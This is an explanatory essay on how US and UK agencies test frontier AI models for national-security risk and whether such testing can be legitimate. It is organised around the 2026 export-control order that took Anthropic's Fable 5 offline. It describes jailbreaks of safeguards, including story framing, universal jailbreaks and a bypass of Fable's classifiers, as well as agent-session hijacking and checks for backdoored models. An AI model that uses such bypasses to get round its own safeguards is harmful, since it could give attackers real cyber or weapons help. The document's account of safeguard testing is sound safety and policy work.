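# Can governments test AI models for national-security risk in a way that is widely accepted as legitimate?

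## What governments test AI models for, and who does the testing

A national-security evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause serious harm to a state, mainly by cyber, biological, chemical or nuclear means. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom run these tests, often on unreleased models and mostly by agreement with the companies that built them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models made by the company Anthropic out of public use.

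The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer count. General-purpose models pick up dangerous skills along with useful ones. Anthropic did not intend its Claude Mythos model as a hacking tool, but it proved able to find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the release and gave a preview version to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as other developers of frontier models.

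### What the tests measure

In cyber, testers check whether a model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. In biology and chemistry, they check whether it can coach someone through making a pathogen or a poison. They also check for the same kind of coaching on nuclear weapons, which officials usually group with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Some testers also cover other abilities. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* how models do on simplified versions of copying themselves across computers and carrying out AI research.

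A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. Commercial models have safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring) meant to stop harmful use. These interfere with testing because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is an example. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the evaluation had shown that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

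In April 2024 UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. With a tool like this, testers write a task, give the model other software to work with, let it work over many turns and then score the outcome, sometimes with another model.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections stop harmful use. Testers leave the protections on and try to get round them. If the model refuses a request for help with a toxin, a tester might have a character in a story make the same request and see whether the model still refuses. A trick that works is called a jailbreak, and one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests is a universal jailbreak. In related work, testers look for ways an outsider could turn a model against its own user. CyberScoop reported that NIST, the US standards agency, worked with OpenAI on the security of its agent, a system that operates a computer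 on the user's behalf. The work uncovered two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers had thought these were useless to an attacker until researchers found they could combine them with a known hijacking technique to take control of the agent's session.

A model can be highly capable and also have strong safeguards, and which matters more depends on who might get hold of it. Good safeguards matter a lot for a model that stays on the company's servers, but much less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter on their own computers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported UK AISI's overall view that protections appear to be improving.

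Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a piece of laboratory work using textbooks and a search engine, and 35 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 35 people in the first group had also succeeded, the uplift would be zero, even if the model could answer difficult chemistry questions. Uplift is the measurement closest to what security officials care about, but the method for measuring it is still unsettled. NIST published draft guidance on it in late 2026 and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

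### The testers

The main civilian tester in the United States is a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The unit began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the same core mission under a new name. In autumn 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The unit is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the events relevant here happened while it was still CAISI.

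NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the unit as industry's main government contact for testing. The unit leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. In addition, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, an unusual duty for an office that measures how dangerous that technology is.

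CAISI can draw on specialists from across the government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the National Institutes of Health and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. The defence department's participants included the National Security Agency, and the energy department's included ten national laboratories. The members agreed to develop test methods together and run joint risk assessments, in fields that also included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

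The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, breaks codes, spies on foreign networks and defends the government's most sensitive systems, so it knows a great deal about hacking but discloses little. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not disclose whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models or his sources, so the scale of this work is hard to judge.

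UK AISI, which the British government called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the closest foreign counterpart to CAISI. In May 2024 it published its first test results, which covered leading models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their capacity to act as agents, and how well their safeguards worked. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily work with its specialists in attacking AI systems. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says this work aims to inform governments about the risks and help the companies fix the weaknesses. UK AISI and CAISI sometimes test models together. In July 2026 UK AISI published their joint finding that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

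### From early access to a report

A test of an American model usually begins with a contract. The US AI Safety Institute announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

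Under such an agreement, a developer gives CAISI access to a new model before release, often in a version with weakened safeguards. CAISI's staff test the model, and evaluators from other agencies may take part and send comments through the TRAINS taskforce. If the questions are secret, the work can move to a classified environment. The developer learns what the testers found and can change the product. CAISI may test again after release. The agencies learn what the model can do, and the process should, in principle, produce a written report.

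CAISI has not published most of its evaluations. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list them, and the figure may combine tests done before and after release. The 2026 reports on named models in NIST's list of publications cover Chinese systems: DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Z.ai models, and Kimi K3. The DeepSeek and Z.ai models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without asking anyone for early access.

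The contracts partly explain the imbalance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) also addressed reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its findings.

### Executive Order 14409

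Until June 2026, American testing relied on these agreements and on whatever the agencies did in private. The president's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a formal procedure. Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence, such as a clearinghouse for software flaws and better tools for rural hospitals and community banks. Section 3 covers model testing.

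Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the procedure: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It lists NIST's director only as one of the people they had to consult.

Their first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks that lets testers compare models. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA alone makes that determination, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments "as appropriate", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)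 reported that the threshold is classified too. On the day of signing, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the label.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability. As the order is worded, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order provides no label based on those findings.

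The officials' other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, not before public release as news accounts often say, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump called off a planned signing of it in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. His adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying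 their releases.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Whether the programme is voluntary in practice is disputed. The order's general provisions also rule out any new right that a company could enforce in court. This wording is standard in executive orders, but it means a developer cannot use this one to challenge the NSA's label.

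The White House finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. Agencies must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and officials from several offices take part in the review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observed that excluding open models is awkward because a dangerous ability remains dangerous when anyone can download it. It also reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the reviews. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework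 covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

### Who would have to accept the results

How widely a test must be accepted depends on how officials use the results. When testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, nearly everyone gains, and the tester needs little trust because the developer can check the flaw itself. CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and a company could lose a customer if its model does poorly in one.

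Other government decisions have been more disruptive. In late June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called "bad news". Choosing trusted partners gives some banks or security firms a head start over others. The administration cleared the broad release in July. According to VandeHei, it also asked AI companies to pause a line of mathematical research after at least three of them told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress towards breaking encryption. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models was the most disruptive, because customers lost products they were already using.

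The developer bears the most direct loss in such cases, but other parties' agreement matters too. Other agencies have to act on a finding they may not have made. Congress decides whether to fund the testers, restrain them or give them legal powers. Outside experts will tell everyone else whether the methods are sound. The public is exposed to the danger if the testers miss something, and goes without the product if they are too cautious. Foreign governments may find that their own citizens' access to a model depends on an American test. Could a government test AI models in a way that gives all these parties good reason to abide by the result, even when it goes against them, and would they in fact do so?

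## What it means to accept a test as legitimate

A government test is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to abide by even the results they dislike. A company will go along with almost any test its model passes, so only unwelcome results can show whether a test is legitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, gave a more exact account for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose members disagree about what justice requires. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. To have that right, its officials must be morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and the people subject to the rules must have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Such reasons hold whatever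 one thinks of the particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow one she thinks silly. Similarly, a developer might think the testers had misjudged its model and still have reason to hold back the release while it appealed.

Legitimacy is used here in the normative sense, meaning that people have good reason to defer to a test's result. Acceptance is observable and means that people abide by the result, whatever their motives. For example, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, and one of them, Fable 5, would have gone offline whether or not the company had good reason to defer.

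Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who stole a model and tested it competently might get valid results. Other people would have reason to believe those results, but not to let the thief decide whether the model's developer could sell it.

Legality is also separate from legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that institutions are legitimate simply because states created them through the proper legal steps. Weak states, they argue, often consent because staying out would harm them too much, so their consent is hardly voluntary. AI companies may be in a similar position, since a company that signs a voluntary testing agreement with a unit of the Commerce Department knows that the same department can restrict its exports. Buchanan and Keohane also note that even in a democracy, voters have very little influence over much of what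 officials do. A classified threshold is an extreme case because voters cannot see what it is.

Trust is an expectation that someone will behave well. People can trust a person who has no right to decide anything. They can also have reason to abide by the decisions of officials they don't much trust, if auditors and courts keep those officials in check.

### Why people support an institution

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy on its finding the organisation easy to understand or taking it for granted. Companies' support for government AI testing looks largely pragmatic, because the testers find flaws that the companies can then fix. That support could disappear the first time a test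 stops a company from launching a model. Buchanan and Keohane argue that moral reasons for support are more stable, because interests change with circumstances. Cognitive legitimacy usually takes time to develop, and the American testing unit has already had three names, which may make it harder for people to become familiar with it.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific advice reaches decision makers in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They found that advice had to be salient (relevant to a decision someone faced), credible (technically sound in the audience's eyes) and legitimate (produced by a process the audience thought fair). Cash (2005), in *So What?*, turned these into three questions: "So what? Do you believe it? Was it fair?" This sense of "legitimate" is narrower than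 Buchanan and Keohane's because it covers only how fair the process seems.

Advice that was too weak on any one of the three qualities tended to fail, even when it did well on the others. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. A related article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concluded that efforts to apply science work better when they improve all three qualities together. AI testers who respond to every complaint with a better benchmark may therefore be working on the wrong problem.

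Research on courts and workplaces suggests that a fair procedure can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* names four elements of a fair procedure: people get to put their side (voice), the authority is neutral, they can trust it, and it treats them with respect. *Governing Amid Diversity* reviews studies in which judgments about fair procedure affected how willingly people accepted a third party's decision. *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy* applies the idea to unpopular Supreme Court rulings. It cites Murphy and Tanenhaus, who suggested that people will accept decisions they think "wrong, even wrongheaded" if they respect the court as generally impartial and competent.

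It is unclear how far this applies to AI companies. Most of the research concerns individuals, and a company with billions of dollars depending on a release date may care less about courteous treatment. The closest evidence on firms comes from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which examined seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care. It concluded that regulators can improve compliance, and their own standing with firms, by matching requirements to risk, consulting the firms and being open with them. That conclusion rests on case studies and interviews, which cannot easily separate the effect of fair treatment from the effect of fines.

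An agency with a bad test might also win acceptance it does not deserve if people find it trustworthy and considerate. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* reports that people's views of a court depended to some degree on whether they thought it found the truth. But fair procedure mattered most through its direct effect on those views, which came mainly from whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about them, and less from whether the courts were neutral or gave people a say.

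### The polygraph, a weak test in wide use

American security agencies have used the polygraph for decades. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions, and the examiner treats stronger reactions as a sign of lying. But an honest person who is afraid of failing can react the same way.

In 1999, after reports that China had stolen nuclear secrets, the Energy Department began developing a polygraph programme to screen about 800 employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003) reports that Congress expanded it to 13,000 people and then to about 20,000. Many scientists at the weapons laboratories objected. A panel reporting to the House intelligence committee called the polygraph an essential tool, but warned that it would not work until "accepted by those who are subject to it". In 2001 Congress asked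 the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence.

The resulting study, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask about. In that setting, polygraph tests distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event in mind and must ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed a secret.

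Screening is also harder because spies are rare. The Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

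The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might still deter spies, draw out confessions and reassure the public. But those benefits come from people's belief in the test. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a working polygraph than to an inactive machine they believe is working. It was more worried that security officials would also believe in the test and relax other precautions.

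Polygraphs remain in use. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that investigators had tested some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military, and Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reported the number of staff tested. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. However, a leak inquiry may be closer than routine screening to the specific-incident use, for which the evidence is better.

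A laboratory scientist may have had a content-independent reason to take the Energy Department's screening test, because Congress had required it and her job depended on it. But she had no such reason to agree that failing made her a security risk. Requiring a test doesn't make it accurate, so validity is part of a test's legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's standard supports this conclusion, since it holds that an institution weakens its claim to rule if it cannot do the job that justifies its existence.

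Whether people accept a weak test also depends on how officials use it. Energy Department rules barred managers from punishing anyone solely for a failed polygraph, and the Council advised any agency still screening with polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. An AI benchmark of uncertain validity is likewise much easier to defend as a reason to investigate a model than as a reason to block it.

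### When the losing side rejects a sound finding

The polygraph study is also an example of the opposite problem. An independent body had reviewed the evidence at Congress's request and published its reasoning, and Congress had directed the Energy Department to base a new programme on the findings. But in April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that polygraph screening would continue.

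As Cumming recounts, Abraham acknowledged the Council's findings but argued that the polygraph was one part of a wider inquiry, that it deterred leaks, and that keeping it served the law's purpose of protecting secrets. The American Polygraph Association disputed the science, citing 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. The department gave way in 2006. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* explains that the department's new rules ended polygraph screening done without specific cause. Under those rules, the *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), people in certain high-risk jobs still faced an evaluation every five years.

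The department had much the same reasons to abide by the study in 2003 as in 2006, so its refusal did not make the study illegitimate. Wide acceptance can't mean that everyone agrees immediately. Abraham's position also shows that people can accept a finding and reject the decision others base on it. A developer might agree that its model can find a certain kind of software flaw and still deny that the model should be withdrawn. Showing what a model can do and deciding what to do about it are separate tasks, and a tester may have good standing for only one of them.

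An agency could abuse this point by dismissing every critic as a sore loser. One safeguard is to ask whether the critic has produced evidence that others can examine. In the early 1980s the CIA claimed that classified research supported its polygraph tests, but it would not share the research with the congressional office reviewing the subject. Others had little reason to change their minds because of research they could not see. A government that relies on secret evidence against an AI model has the same problem.

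Even evidence that is public and easy to check may not persuade people. Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues that citizens who cannot judge complex science can still judge whether trustworthy experts agree. She finds that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do this for climate change. Yet surveys showed a gap between the scientific consensus and public opinion.

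### What each audience would need to see

The people and institutions affected by AI testing have different things to lose, so they would look for different things in a test.

| Audience | An unwelcome result | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A delayed or blocked release | The evidence against the model, a chance to answer it, and protection for trade secrets |
| Their rivals | Clearance or early access for a competitor | The same tests and thresholds for every company |
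| Security agencies | Clearance for a model they think dangerous | Testers who know current methods of attack, and control over sensitive details |
| Legislators | A costly ban, or a danger that testers missed | A legal basis, a record of decisions, and officials they can question |
| Independent researchers | A finding that contradicts their own work | The tasks, scoring rules and error rates, and enough access to repeat the test |
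| The public | The loss of a useful product, or harm from a model that passed | A plain explanation, and agreement among experts with no stake in the answer |
| Other states | An American decision that cuts off their citizens | Evidence their own experts can check, and some say in decisions that affect them |

The audiences also influence one another. Cash and colleagues found that people who cannot evaluate technical information themselves often judge it by who helped produce it, and are more likely to think it credible when others already do. Few legislators will read a benchmark's scoring rules, but many will notice if independent researchers call the benchmark worthless. Researchers may therefore have an influence on acceptance that is out of proportion to their numbers.

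### The argument that broad acceptance is impossible

These needs give a sceptic the materials for a simple argument:

1. A test has broad acceptance only if every major audience abides by results it dislikes.
2. An audience will abide by a result it dislikes only if it has seen what it needs to see.
3. Some audiences' needs conflict.
4. No procedure can meet conflicting needs.
5. Therefore no test can have broad acceptance.

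The third premise has plenty of support. Researchers need the test tasks in order to check them, but security agencies need to keep some tasks from attackers. Developers want a say in how testers examine their models, but rivals and the public want testers to be independent of developers. A company wants time to appeal, but an agency that fears an attack wants to act at once. Cash and colleagues found similar tensions in environmental science, where involving decision makers made the research more relevant to them but could also make it look politically biased.

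Pozniak and Sania (2026) observe in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments using AI in foreign policy have strategic reasons to hide their evaluation standards, and that the companies selling it have commercial reasons to say little. If the same is true of national-security testing, secrecy may be especially hard to reduce, because the two parties that control most of the information both gain from withholding it.

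The first premise, though, is too demanding. The Energy Department resisted the polygraph study for three years, but the study still changed policy. Buchanan and Keohane reject a similar requirement that states be unanimous, because it would give tyrannies a veto. Requiring every AI company to agree would let each one veto the test of its own model.

The conflicts are also less absolute than the third premise suggests. Cash and colleagues found that including more people could make research more credible as well as fairer, because the newcomers sometimes knew things the experts did not. Some needs can also be met indirectly. For example, a researcher with a security clearance could check secret tasks for colleagues who will never see them, if they trust her.

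### Agreeing on a procedure instead

A more ambitious reply is to dispute the second premise. People who disagree about a result can still abide by it if they have agreed on how to reach it. Losing candidates do this when they concede elections. AI companies that disagree about how dangerous their models are might still agree on who runs the tests, when to set the threshold and who hears appeals.

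Buchanan and Keohane argue that people with different moral views can support an institution together only if none of them insists on the arrangement they would like best. Under their standard, an institution should avoid persistent serious injustice, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own declared procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it does so and to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable. The first three criteria are not absolute requirements, but the more fully an institution meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

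The reply is partly right, and Tyler's research suggests that people do behave this way. But the disagreement can move to the choice of procedure. The company whose model is best at hacking knows that a low cyber threshold will affect it first, and a company that publishes its models' weights knows that a rule demanding strong safeguards will hurt it most. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that parties who all want some institution may each prefer a different one. Agreement would probably be easier before anyone knows whose model will fail, but there are so few frontier developers that they can often guess.

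Agreement on a procedure also cannot make a test valid. A court ruling can settle a dispute between two companies even if experts think the judge got it wrong, but no ruling changes whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A fair panel could still clear a model that someone then uses in an attack, and the panel's fairness would not make up for the harm. The parties would therefore need to agree on who decides and on what counts as good evidence, which experts dispute.

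People must also be able to tell whether officials followed the procedure. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that outsiders who cannot inspect an institution's work can watch whether it answers requests for information, and presume it is illegitimate if it persistently refuses. That rule puts a classified test at a disadvantage, and someone whom outsiders trust would have to check it for them. The problem is harder between rival states because they have no common authority to run the procedure.

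The impossibility argument fails as a proof, but a government can't answer it just by announcing a procedure. The government would have to treat the affected company fairly, which includes giving it reasons and a chance to respond. The test would have to be valid for the particular danger being assessed, and the testers would need the expertise to run and interpret it. They would also have to be independent of the companies they test and of politicians who want a certain answer. Enough of the work would have to be open for outsiders to check it, directly or through people they trust. Assessors would need shared standards so that their results could be compared, and the law would have to make clear what the government may do with those results. For the results to count abroad, other governments would have to recognise them.

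## Fair procedure: the order that took Fable 5 offline

A fair procedure gives the people who stand to lose from a decision a real chance to show that it is mistaken. Suppose an inspector finds something worrying in a restaurant kitchen. The owner should know the hygiene rules beforehand and hear about the problem before the inspector acts on it (notice). The inspector should explain in writing why the kitchen has to close (reasons) and show the owner the laboratory results (disclosure of evidence). The owner should be able to respond (a chance to reply). If only the fish is bad, the inspector should stop only the sale of fish (proportion). Other restaurants should face the same standard (consistency). Someone other than the inspector should be able to overturn the closure (review).

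Tyler's research suggests that people accept bad news more readily when they are treated this way. Most of these elements also help catch mistakes. An owner who sees the laboratory results can point out that the sample came from a different kitchen. A government that skips these steps is more likely to anger a company and to be wrong about its model.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 against two Anthropic models is the best test case for these elements. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

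### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that lets defenders find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look harmful. The company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. This "safety margin" meant that someone who narrowly got past the classifiers would usually reach only low-risk material.

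Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

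Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable after its release. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. People familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. A source told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that Amazon was instead responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

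Senior officials met on Friday morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that the caller did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls that day with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They wanted him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but he argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify doing so.

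Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) printed the main passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

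### The officials' case

Officials could begin their case with Anthropic's own repeated warnings that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. Fable was a Mythos-class model with safeguards added, so if the safeguards failed, the public would have access to the kind of model Anthropic had warned about.

David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the fullest on-the-record account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He thought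 a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

Other officials went further, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

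They also objected to how Anthropic behaved. Fox Business' sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's opening position when the warning came was that "this is not a real issue". An official complained that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". On this account, Anthropic dismissed the first serious warning from outside the company, after months of raising concerns about its own technology.

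The argument holds even if Amazon's demonstration was not alarming in itself, because a minor gap in the safeguards is a reason to worry about more serious ones.

### Anthropic's case

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. According to Anthropic, Fable had identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities in the demonstration it examined, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

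Anthropic also pointed to the testing before the launch, in which the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks would turn up, because it suspected that no developer could yet prevent them all. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a product, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing models.

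Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. People close to the company also denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

On 30 June, Anthropic published further results showing that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task and all succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

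Anthropic ran these tests itself, with its most important product at stake. But a false claim would have been risky, because the officials and Amazon had the report and could repeat the tests. The results are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new, though they can't show how far someone could have pushed the same technique. Anthropic believed the technique reached only into the safety margin, while officials believed it gave access to everything the margin was meant to protect.

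### What outside experts said

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove its ability to do so without making the model worse for defenders. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

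Anthropic chose its reviewer, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. A few days later, though, the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report considered the order an overreaction.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter had more than 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 the next morning. The signatories included security executives and researchers from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", while Chinese models were only months behind.

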